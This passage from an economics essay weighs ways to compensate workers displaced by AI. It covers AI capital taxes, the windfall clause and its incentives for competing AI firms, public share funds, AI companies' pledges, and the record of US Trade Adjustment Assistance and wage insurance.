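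The tax raises little at first because there is little AI capital to tax. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, adjusted for quality and measured in 2019 dollars, but was still worth less than 5% of the country's buildings and other structures. If AI capital earned 20% a year and the government took half the earnings, the $62.5 billion raised would pay about five million people $12,000 each.

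Cheaper AI improves the result, because firms then accumulate more AI capital. If the price of AI halves, the tax rate that raises the most revenue makes low-skill workers better off and improves overall welfare, but leaves high-skill workers and entrepreneurs slightly worse off. Luduvice and Pinheiro did not look for the best possible tax or try to leave every group at least as well off as before.

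They also simulated a basic income of about $12,000 a year for everyone, roughly a fifth of the average worker's income. Even if the price of AI halved, the AI tax could not fund this alone, so they combined it with a broad consumption tax. Low-skill workers gain and the other two groups lose. Output falls, and the lower price no longer leads to growth in AI capital.

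## Testing a windfall clause as the source of the money

A government that wants to compensate workers has to pass a tax, collect it and deal with how people respond to it. A windfall clause would instead raise the money through a promise AI firms make in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues presented the idea in 2020 as one tool among several for a narrow set of unlikely outcomes, and they were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

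### How much a firm would pay

Under the proposal, a firm's payment for a year depends on its profit before income tax as a percentage of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces that year). O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated this with four brackets. The dollar amounts below are based on the IMF's April projection that world output in 2026 would be $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

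| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. A firm with a profit of 2% of world output ($2,526 billion) would owe nothing on the first $126 billion, $11 billion on the next $1,137 billion and $253 billion on the rest. Its total payment would be $264 billion, about 10% of its profit.

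No firm in history has come near that. O'Keefe and colleagues found no past example of a firm that earned more than 1% of world output. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% in 2018.

"The Windfall Clause" ties its brackets to world output because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world. Its 1% rate roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. This low rate would let everyone test the arrangements while little money was at stake, and a firm that had made small payments for years would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

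### Why a firm might sign early

O'Keefe and colleagues expected a firm that signed to gain customer goodwill, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and some protection from hostile governments. These benefits would begin at signing, while the payments might not fall due for decades, if ever.

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga is an example of a company that waited until it was already rich before offering to share its wealth. It made large profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

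The legal argument also depends on signing early. Delaware law, which governs many of the largest American companies, lets directors give to charity if they believe the gift serves the company. The gift must be reasonable, and courts have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A payment of $264 billion would slightly exceed that share of the firm's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should consider the promise's expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him over $5 billion but were reasonable pay when the company was small.

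"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the promise costs $649 million today, compared with the $414 million given by Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015 (both in 2010 dollars).

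The cost of signing rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. Suppose that in 2026 a firm saw a 10% chance of earning 2% of world output every year from 2036. By the same method, and ignoring growth in the world economy, signing would cost it $92 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as in the 2020 example after adjusting for inflation. Its directors would have to argue that goodwill and easier hiring were worth that much. The firms most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the weakest legal case for signing.

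### Why the compensation corollary does not support the clause

In Stolper and Samuelson's model, a windfall clause would raise no money, because constant returns and competition leave firms with no pure profit. When imported watches became 10% cheaper in the earlier example, capital owners gained 5.5% of national income, but no firm earned a windfall.

Company accounts count the normal return on a firm's own capital as profit, so a firm that owned its machines would report some profit even if it earned no rent. If capital receives a third of world income, such a firm would have to own 0.3% of the world's capital before it owed anything under the clause, and 3% before it reached the 20% rate. With constant returns to scale, a large firm has no lower costs than a small one, so there is no reason to expect any firm to grow to that size.

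The corollary therefore supports a transfer from the owners of whichever factor gains, such as capital owners in the watch example or AI builders in Jackson and Kanik's model. To justify collecting from AI firms instead, one has to argue that these firms earn rents, meaning income they could give up without changing what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that collecting from these firms is fair because the public has paid for much of the basic research and for educating the engineers, and bears many of the risks.

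This argument would apply just as well if AI raised every worker's wage, and it gives displaced workers no better claim to the money than anyone else.

The clause also targets rents imprecisely, because the payment depends on the size of the profit but not on the capital that produced it. Suppose two firms each earn $2,526 billion, one on capital of $25 trillion and the other on $2.5 trillion, and investors could earn 10% elsewhere. The first firm earns only the normal return, while about nine tenths of the second firm's profit is rent. Both owe $264 billion. The payment cuts the first firm's return to about 9%, so its investors would have earned more elsewhere.

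### What the leading AI companies earn now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two best-known AI developers, makes a profit. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss was $567 million (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's Q3 2026 Operating Loss Comes In at $567 Million*). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. This was up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, although revenue had grown by around 50% (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

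At these rates the two companies together take in $108 billion a year. Even if they merged and had no costs, their profit would still be $18 billion below the level at which a signatory makes its first payment.

This could change quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 grew 13-fold, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At a 30% profit margin, a company would reach the first threshold with annual revenue of $421 billion, about six times Anthropic's current rate. But reaching the 20% bracket at the same margin would take $4.2 trillion in annual revenue, about 62 times the current rate.

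Anthropic's accounts also show that the size of a payment could depend heavily on how the clause defines profit. The company's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, some 40 times its operating loss. Associated Press put its net loss over nine months at $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. O'Keefe and colleagues would count all income before tax, so a charge like this could reduce a payment. A signatory that earned $1,350 billion from its operations would owe $29 billion. If it also recorded a $94 billion charge, it would fall out of the 20% bracket and owe $11 billion, although its operations had earned the same amount.

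### Gains that signatories would not share

Much of the money that customers pay AI developers goes to other companies. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion over the next 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If AI's rents end up with the firms that design chips or own data centres, a clause signed only by AI developers would not cover those rents. O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. That would include a bank or retailer that used AI to become enormously profitable, but such a firm would have less reason to sign because people don't generally think of it as an AI company.

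The payment also depends on how many firms share the profit. The next table splits a total profit of 2% of world output equally among different numbers of firms, all of which have signed the clause.

| Number of firms | Profit of each firm | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,526 billion | $264 billion |
| 2 | $1,263 billion | $23 billion |
| 4 | $631 billion | $20 billion |
| 20 | $126 billion | 0 |

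Adding a second firm reduces the payment by more than 90%, even if the two never compete on price and together earn as much as a monopolist would.

If AI companies compete, more of the gain goes to buyers. In the earlier example of a model that cost $10 billion to train, a monopoly price reduced both the buyers' gain and the total gain. If that example were scaled up until monopoly profits reached the windfall clause's brackets, signatories would pay only under monopoly, where society gains less from AI than it would under competition.

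O'Keefe and colleagues might answer that they designed the clause for extreme concentrations of profit, and that it is less needed if competition spreads the gains. This is a reasonable answer about inequality between shareholders and everyone else. But a translator can lose as much to cheap AI from twenty competing firms as to expensive AI from one, and probably more, since the price of AI limits what anyone will pay for a translation.

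### Whether displaced workers would receive enough, in time

Workers can lose jobs and wages long before any firm earns a windfall. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed occupations began to fall behind in late 2022, when the leading AI developers were far below the first threshold. In Jackson and Kanik's model, too, even a tax on all of the AI monopolist's profit covers only a small part of the early losses.

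The payments would also start small. Fully compensating five million displaced workers who each lost $20,000 a year would cost $100 billion a year. A single signatory would have to earn $1.7 trillion in annual profit, or 1.35% of world output, to provide that much. A signatory that earned $500 billion, far more than any company has earned in a year, would pay less than $4 billion.

Even a large payment does little for each person if everyone on earth shares it. The $264 billion from a firm earning 2% of world output would give eight billion people $33 each, or 13 million displaced workers about $20,000 each. Without choosing between these uses, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that independent bodies, which they call distributors, should spend the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from AI. In a shorter version of the proposal, they suggested retraining, or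 paying people for community work that would otherwise be unpaid.

They also wanted distributors to do as much good as possible with each dollar. A distributor with that goal would probably spend the money on the world's poorest people, because $20,000 can do far more for them than for an unemployed American programmer. That may be the better use of the money, but AI has not displaced most of those people, and the 1941 corollary is about compensating those who lost, in proportion to their loss.

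The clause compares more favourably with taxes in countries where AI creates losers but few winners to tax, such as those that sell translation or call-centre work. Governments rarely send much of their tax revenue abroad, whereas a distributor of windfall money could spend it wherever the losses were. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a primary advantage of the clause. They also note that AI may block the usual route to development for poor countries, which is offering manufacturers cheap labour. They leave open whether to give the same amount to each country, the same amount to each person, or more to poorer countries.

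### Holding the firm to its promise

A signatory that owed $264 billion a year could spend heavily to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways it might try.

A firm that signed a windfall clause might move profits to a subsidiary or parent company that never signed. To prevent this, the contract could bind the parent and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. The firm might also pay out its profits as dividends before it pays what it owes under the clause, but a binding clause creates a debt, and companies may only pay dividends from what remains after their debts.

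A firm that had signed the clause might also try to avoid it by selling its AI to a firm that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the shareholders would not gain from this, because the proceeds of the sale would themselves count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, of which the shareholders would keep $1 trillion after the payments. (These proportions come from their illustration, and the share given away is far larger than under their brackets.) A buyer would pay at most $3 trillion, and the clause would take its share of that, so the shareholders would still keep at most $1 trillion. This argument covers only assets that a firm can sell, not researchers who leave to start a new company with knowledge that the firm cannot stop them from using.

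O'Keefe and colleagues were more worried about a firm that refused to pay. A company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might bribe or threaten officials, or use its own AI to win in court. They suggested giving the distributors shares in the firm, making the firm pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. They acknowledged that a contract cannot guarantee the rule of law it depends on. A tax has the same weakness, but a government has more ways to collect money than a charity does.

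### When competing firms would join

A firm that signs a windfall clause may worry that investors will prefer rivals that keep all their profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so signing can't put a firm at a disadvantage. They ask when the clause would make all the firms better off.

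In the model, firms race to develop a powerful AI system. Each chooses how much care to take, and more care means slower progress. The winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. A firm that loses the race still gets some benefit if the winner avoids disaster. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away part of the prize, so winning matters less and the winner can take more care.

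In the main example, two firms compete, and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Without a windfall clause, the chance of disaster is 23%, and a firm's expected payoff is 58% of what a certain, safe victory would be worth. If both firms pledge the entire prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, so the risk of disaster disappears. Each firm then gets only the satisfaction of seeing the prize go to good causes, so it is better off signing if it values a dollar given away at 58 cents or more.

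Firms have more reason to sign a windfall clause as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the paper's formulas give a 45% chance of disaster without a clause, and a firm would sign even if it valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents.

A firm that cares only about profit places no value on money it donates, so according to the model it would never sign a windfall clause. Forcing it to sign would not make it race more carefully either, because the clause would reduce the value of winning and the value of losing by the same proportion.

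A mild clause also reduces the chance of disaster much less than a full one. Suppose firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents and pledge a tenth of the prize, about what the 2020 brackets require when profits equal 2% of world output. In the two-firm example, the chance of disaster falls only from 22.9% to 21.6%, and the firms end up very slightly worse off than without a clause. The result that firms gain from joining depends on pledges far larger than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

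Bova and colleagues also find that once the firms know who is ahead, the leader would usually still prefer the clause to having none, though it would like to negotiate a weaker one. But a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe and still win has nothing to gain from the clause. The requirement that everyone sign is also hard to meet, because one developer that refused, perhaps in another country, would release all the others.

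In this model, the money serves only to make the race less intense, and it does this best if it goes to causes the firms already like. Those causes need not include workers displaced by the winner's AI.

### The clause as insurance

The clause is easier to defend as insurance against an extreme outcome than as a way to pay for ordinary displacement. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out that workers could never buy insurance against AI. Under a windfall clause, innovators in effect give them some before anyone knows who will win. Nobody pays anything if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but if one firm comes to earn several per cent of world output, the money arrives when governments may badly need it.

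Korinek and Lockwood make this argument for windfall clauses and public ownership of shares in AI companies. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages and tax capital relatively lightly, so their revenue would fall if income moved from workers to capital. A claim on AI profits would grow in that case.

A firm's promise to share a windfall can cost it little and still be valuable to the public. O’Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders discount distant costs heavily, while the public has less reason to discount harms such as a lasting concentration of power. A dollar is also worth more to someone without an income than to the shareholder who gives it up. Both points are sound, but they don't make the expected payment large. A 1% chance of $264 billion a year is worth about $2.6 billion a year on average, before discounting.

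The clause has a more serious defect as insurance for workers, because payment depends on the firm's profit and not on the workers' losses. In Korinek and Suh's example where wages fell by 85%, the gains went to capital owners in general. If thousands of firms owned that capital, the clause would pay the workers nothing even though they had lost most of their income.

### Profit taxes and public funds

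A tax on profits or a public fund that owns shares would avoid some of these problems. The table compares what each would raise if AI profits were 2% of world output and went either to one firm or equally to twenty firms.

| Source of money | One firm | Twenty equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause that every firm has signed | $264 billion | 0 |
| Public fund that owns 10% of every firm | $253 billion | $253 billion |
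| 20% tax on all profit | $505 billion | $505 billion |

The tax raises more because it applies from the first dollar, and firms cannot decline to pay it. A government can also design a tax to fall on rents. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, which lets firms deduct their investments immediately but not the interest on their debts. The government in effect pays part of the cost of each investment and takes the same part of the proceeds, so on balance it collects nothing from an investment that earns only the normal return. This works only if the government treats losses like profits. At a rate of 20%, an operating loss like OpenAI's in the third quarter would entitle the company to about $2.2 billion from taxpayers, which few voters would welcome. A windfall tax that applies only above a certain rate of return is a simpler alternative.

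O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax might be better overall, and were willing to let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they thought a few firms would be easier to persuade than a political majority, and feared that a firm with a windfall would be rich enough to block any new tax. A clause signed in advance could at least set a minimum while governments debated a tax.

Public funds have a longer record. Sovereign wealth funds, which governments invest for their citizens, held over $8 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, including over $1 trillion in Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income. A fund can own shares in both chip makers and companies that use AI, so it does not have to guess which firm will earn the rents. It can also sell shares before the companies make any profit, since investors pay in advance for the profits they expect.

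But a government that buys shares at the market price takes nothing from the winners. If it pays $100 for shares worth $100, it has exchanged one asset for another, and it comes out ahead only if AI companies do better than investors expected. The fund is still useful as insurance, because it does well in the outcomes where workers may do badly. To transfer wealth from the winners, the government has to get the shares free or at a discount. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss universal basic capital, under which individuals would own the shares.

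### What AI companies have promised so far

Most existing commitments involve a share of equity or profits. When Google prepared to go public in 2004, it announced that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work. OpenAI went further in 2019 by capping its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and committing anything above that to its nonprofit parent. A cap on the return per dollar invested comes closer to separating rent from normal profit than a threshold set as a share of world output does.

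OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, before there was a windfall to share. Its nonprofit foundation instead received about 26% of the company's shares, with a right to more if their price rose more than tenfold. The new arrangement may provide more money. If OpenAI earned 2% of world output, a 26% stake would entitle the foundation to $657 billion of the profit, two and a half times the payment under the 2020 brackets. The foundation can also sell shares while the company is still making losses. But the change shows that a company can renegotiate a promise about distant profits as those profits become more likely. The foundation's first large commitment, of $25 billion, was for health and protection against the risks of AI, not for displaced workers.

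At Anthropic, the main pledges are personal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares, which the company would match. These gifts can begin as soon as the donors can sell their shares, without waiting for a profit of $126 billion. The donors decide who receives the money, and a worker who loses a job to AI has no claim on it.

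## Testing displacement compensation as the way to pay it out

A tax, a public fund or a windfall clause can raise money, but someone then has to decide which workers receive it. Displacement compensation usually goes to people who have lost a job, whereas the loss in the Stolper–Samuelson theorem is a lower wage for every worker, whether or not they change jobs. In the watch example, about 9 of the 100 workers moved from watches to wheat, but all 100 took a 15% pay cut, so repaying only those who moved would make up about 9% of the loss.

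### Lower wages and lost jobs

When a change both lowers wages and puts people out of work, a scheme that compensates only laid-off workers reaches more of the total loss at first, but its share of that loss soon shrinks. Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000 a year. AI lowers the wage for their work by 5%, to $47,500, and employers lay off four of them. Those four find jobs at the new wage after six months out of work.

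| Period | Loss of the four laid-off workers | Loss of the other 96 | Share of the total loss that falls on the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $105,000 | $240,000 | 30% |
| Each later year | $10,000 | $240,000 | 4% |
| Ten years | $195,000 | $2,400,000 | 8% |

Over ten years, a scheme that repaid the four in full would leave 92% of the loss uncovered. If the four never got back to the going wage and earned 25% less than before, their share of the ten-year loss would rise from 8% to 19%.

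There are still good reasons to start with displaced workers. Each loses $26,250 in the first year, compared with $2,500 for a colleague who keeps the job. A layoff also has a date and leaves a record, whereas a 5% fall in the going wage may show up only as raises that workers don't get. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) explains that adjustment programmes usually target losses that are significant, persistent and concentrated on people whom a government can identify.

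However, a scheme that pays only after a layoff can encourage layoffs. A firm whose prices have fallen can cut pay or cut staff, and compensation makes cutting staff easier. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, raises a version of this concern about American trade policy, which is that an employer may let more workers go once it learns they qualify for help.

### Who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance

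The United States tried for six decades to compensate workers who lost their jobs to trade. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and needed union support. He argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". TAA was close to the bribe that Stolper and Samuelson had in mind.

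A group of at least three workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre could petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then checked whether imports had cut the firm's sales or the firm had moved production abroad. From 2002, suppliers and customers of such firms could qualify too. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant within a period of about three years could claim. The programme also covered some people whose employers had cut their hours and wages. It did not cover workers elsewhere whose pay fell because laid-off factory workers were competing for the same jobs.

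The argument for making workers prove why they lost their jobs is that compensation is supposed to repay a particular harm. Without proof, a fund meant for workers displaced by trade would also pay people who lost their jobs in a merger or a recession. But proof takes time, and officials can misjudge the cause. According to Leibenluft, the government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the programme's first six years or so. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and by 1980 officials were approving 81% of claims. In 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration became stricter, they approved fewer than 15%.

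The outcome also depended on who handled the case. Some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did, and Hyman used these differences to study the programme's effects.

Many people who qualified never used the programme. Hyman reports that petitions from 1974 to 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers and that officials approved about 63% of them. An earlier evaluation found that 25% to 45% of workers offered the benefits took them up. If that rate held throughout the period, between 16 and 28 of every 100 workers covered by a petition received any benefits.

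The programme also stayed small when imports surged. Leibenluft notes that, by one estimate, Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, while TAA covered roughly 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### What the programme paid, and for how long

A compensation scheme can measure a worker's loss against the old wage, which is on record, or against an estimate of what the worker would have earned without the change. A flat payment avoids both calculations but overpays some people and underpays others.

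TAA's main cash benefit continued the worker's weekly unemployment benefit, so its size depended on past pay and not on how much less the next job paid. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), unemployment insurance and TAA payments together could last up to 130 weeks. Unemployment insurance and the first stage of TAA covered the first 52 weeks. A worker enrolled in training could receive another 65 weeks, and then 13 more to finish the course.

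Longer-lasting payments cover more of a lasting loss, but they can give people less reason to look for work. TAA dealt with this by tying most of the cash to training. This requirement excluded people who only wanted an income while they searched for a job, and participants gave up earnings while they trained.

Even 130 weeks was short compared with how long the losses lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that Chinese import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but employment and income per person were still lower in the exposed areas in 2019. They also concluded that average real incomes had fallen in many of these areas, even on generous estimates of the gains from cheaper goods.

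*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme spent about $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022. That is about $27,000 each, including the cost of training, so the help was substantial for those who got it, but the total was small because few people did.

### What areas exposed to Chinese imports received

An earlier study, *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), estimated how much government payments made up for lost income. It compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which specialised in goods such as toys and furniture, where Chinese exports grew quickly. American demand could also have raised imports, so the study isolated the part of the growth that matched China's exports to other rich countries.

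For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult. Government payments rose by about $58 per resident, including children and pensioners.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
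| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments, including smaller ones | $57.73 |

Spread over working-age adults alone, the $58 comes to about $80, or 15% of the lost wages. TAA replaced about 6 cents of every $100 in lost wages. Some of these estimates are imprecise, including the one for TAA, but it would have to be far too low for TAA to have replaced a substantial share of the lost wages.

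Disability benefits rose more than thirty times as much as TAA payments, and most people who start receiving disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die. The United States therefore compensated some of the people who lost out from trade for a long time, but largely through a programme that requires them to show they cannot work.

In a separate calculation, Autor and colleagues traced $331 of the annual loss per adult to people who no longer had jobs and $156 to lower weekly pay among those still working. A scheme that paid only the jobless would therefore have missed about a third of the loss. Pay fell in sectors outside manufacturing, where spending had dropped and former factory workers were looking for jobs. It did not fall measurably in manufacturing, possibly because the most productive workers were the ones who stayed.

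Like the robot estimates, this comparison between areas misses any nationwide effect, which is the kind the theorem predicts. If Chinese imports also lowered wages nationwide, lower pay accounted for more than a third of the loss.

Other economists have questioned the size of the estimates. A critique published by AEI, an American think tank, reports that the effect of imports was 21% smaller for the years after 2000 and 63% smaller for the 1990s when re-estimated. If wages fell by less than $549, the payments replaced a larger share of the loss, but the share that came from TAA was still tiny.

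There is some evidence that compensation reduced opposition to trade where workers received it. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which found that job losses to foreign competition reduced support for the president's party more in places where officials had rejected more TAA applications. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with a record of successful applications later filed fewer requests for protection from imports. These are correlations between places, but they fit the idea that people who lose from a change accept it more readily if they are paid. Unions, which had supported the bargain in 1962, were calling TAA "burial insurance" by the 1970s.

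### Whether retraining works

Cash replaces lost income immediately and lets people decide how to use it. Retraining costs more at first, but it can raise a worker's earnings for years, so it might make up for a larger loss than the government could afford to cover in cash.

For a long time, evaluations of TAA were discouraging. The best known, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people who did not take part. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and many finished their courses during the Great Recession.

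Hyman avoided the problem of choosing a comparison group by using the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could have very different chances of approval depending on which investigator handled their petition. If investigators were assigned almost at random, later differences in the workers' earnings come from the programme. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in US census records. Those who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher pay, and the rest from working more.

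The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suggests that the skills people learned had become obsolete, because the gains faded only in states where training courses were short. This is worrying because AI could make new skills obsolete even faster. Hyman estimates that the programme's spending returned between zero and 9.1% a year.

Training also made workers in areas with high unemployment about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Moving helps only if there are better jobs to move to. If AI lowers wages in most office occupations at once, retraining from one to another will not restore workers' old incomes.

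### How well wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It came closest of the TAA benefits to measuring the loss the theorem describes. From 2009, workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year.

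Because this benefit began at age 50, Hyman and colleagues could compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefit rules also become more lenient at that age, so the researchers subtracted the same before-and-after difference among workers whose petitions officials had denied. The study covered 76,500 workers.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect had faded to zero after four years, by which time eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments. They returned to work about three months sooner. Although the subsidy made worse-paid jobs more attractive, eligible workers did not end up in such jobs, probably because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

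The programme also appears to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and saved the government $10,800 through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. Unlike most ways of paying compensation, wage insurance may therefore need no money from the winners.

But wage insurance restored only a small part of what people had lost. Workers in the study had earned about $11,900 a quarter before losing their jobs, or $190,000 over four years at that rate. Those just too young for wage insurance earned about $69,000 in the four years after the layoff, roughly $121,000 less. The additional $18,000 covered about 15% of that gap. Some of them might have stopped working even without the layoff, but most of the loss clearly remained.

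The results may also depend on the programme's small size. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower pay and let the government cover half the cut. More people would also compete for the same jobs. The estimates apply only to workers aged about 50, and effects could differ for older and younger people. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of records from Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

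Wage insurance could in principle also cover people who keep their jobs at lower pay. In the example of 100 workers, paying everyone half of the 5% cut would cost $125,000 a year once the four were back at work, compared with $5,000 for the four alone. Covering everyone would also give an employer and its staff a reason to agree on a lower wage on paper and make up the difference in other ways.

### The end of the programme

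Congress let TAA lapse on 1 July 2022. Since then, the government has not been allowed to investigate petitions or approve new groups of workers. Petitions kept arriving, and 1,147 were waiting by March 2025, covering 192,296 workers, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). Workers who had won approval before the deadline but still had their jobs that day lost their eligibility, including about 1,900 at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee.

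The programme still exists for people who qualified earlier, because they keep a lifetime right to training. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million for it, compared with the $790 million appropriated in 2017. Most of the money would keep state offices ready for claims, though none may come. The department wants to move trade-affected workers into the general system for job seekers and drop the separate procedures for establishing why they lost their jobs.

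The lapse also bears on the argument for compensation, because the tariff cuts that TAA was meant to accompany did not expire with it. A government that promises to compensate people who lose out from AI can likewise stop paying after the change has become irreversible.

### What is harder with AI

Imports pass through customs, so an investigator can check whether they rose as a firm's sales fell, but AI leaves no such record. A translation agency that never used AI may still close because a rival uses it or because its clients have started using a chatbot themselves. Employers also have reasons to blame AI or deny its role. Most would blame it if doing so brought their former staff more money at no cost to the firm, but few would if it triggered a tax or a fee. TAA's investigators already found it difficult to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

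Young people whom firms have stopped hiring in exposed occupations would be even harder to compensate. They have no former employer to file a petition, no layoff date and no old wage to insure. If the firms in the example of 100 workers had left four vacancies unfilled instead of laying off four people, a displacement scheme would have paid nothing. A government could subsidise first jobs or training for everyone entering an exposed occupation, but it could not tell which of them AI had kept out of work.

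Pay can also fall without any layoffs. A freelance illustrator who earns half as much per picture has lost a great deal without losing a job. An employee might lose 5% by going two years without the usual raises, and the employer's records would show the same salary as before.

AI's effects may also be less concentrated in particular towns. This could spare workers the local slumps that followed Chinese competition, in which shops and restaurants suffered along with factories. But scattered losses are less visible, and the people affected may find it harder to organise and demand compensation.

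### Current proposals

Leibenluft notes that members of Congress, researchers and AI companies have pointed to TAA as a model for helping workers displaced by AI, often with little reflection on what went wrong with it. Anthropic, for instance, included a version of TAA for AI in a list of policy ideas it published in October 2025.

One bill now in Congress would revive TAA itself. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists 29 Democratic sponsors, no Republicans, and no progress since the House referred the bill to a committee in March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) starts from the law as it stood in June 2021 and would repeal the provision that automatically cut the programme back. If the revived programme kept the old test, it would help a call-centre worker whose job moved abroad, but not one whose employer replaced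 the job with AI.

Another bill would collect the information that a compensation scheme for AI would need. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that major companies and federal agencies report how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled jobs would help officials estimate the harm to people looking for their first job, but it wouldn't identify those people.

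The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending TAA to all permanent job losses from trade, technology or major changes in government policy. For automation, the Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, which officials would consider alongside information about each layoff. This would be easier than investigating each employer from scratch, but the list could miss new kinds of displacement and would need constant revision.

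Leibenluft would go further and presume that workers in high-risk occupations or industries qualify as soon as they lose their jobs. They might also get help before a layoff, while they still have time to change careers. Because TAA applicants often waited months or years, Leibenluft wants a deadline for approving claims. Older workers would also be offered wage insurance. Funding could rise automatically with the number of people displaced, and taxes on those who profit most from AI could pay for it. Congress tried something similar in 1974, creating a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

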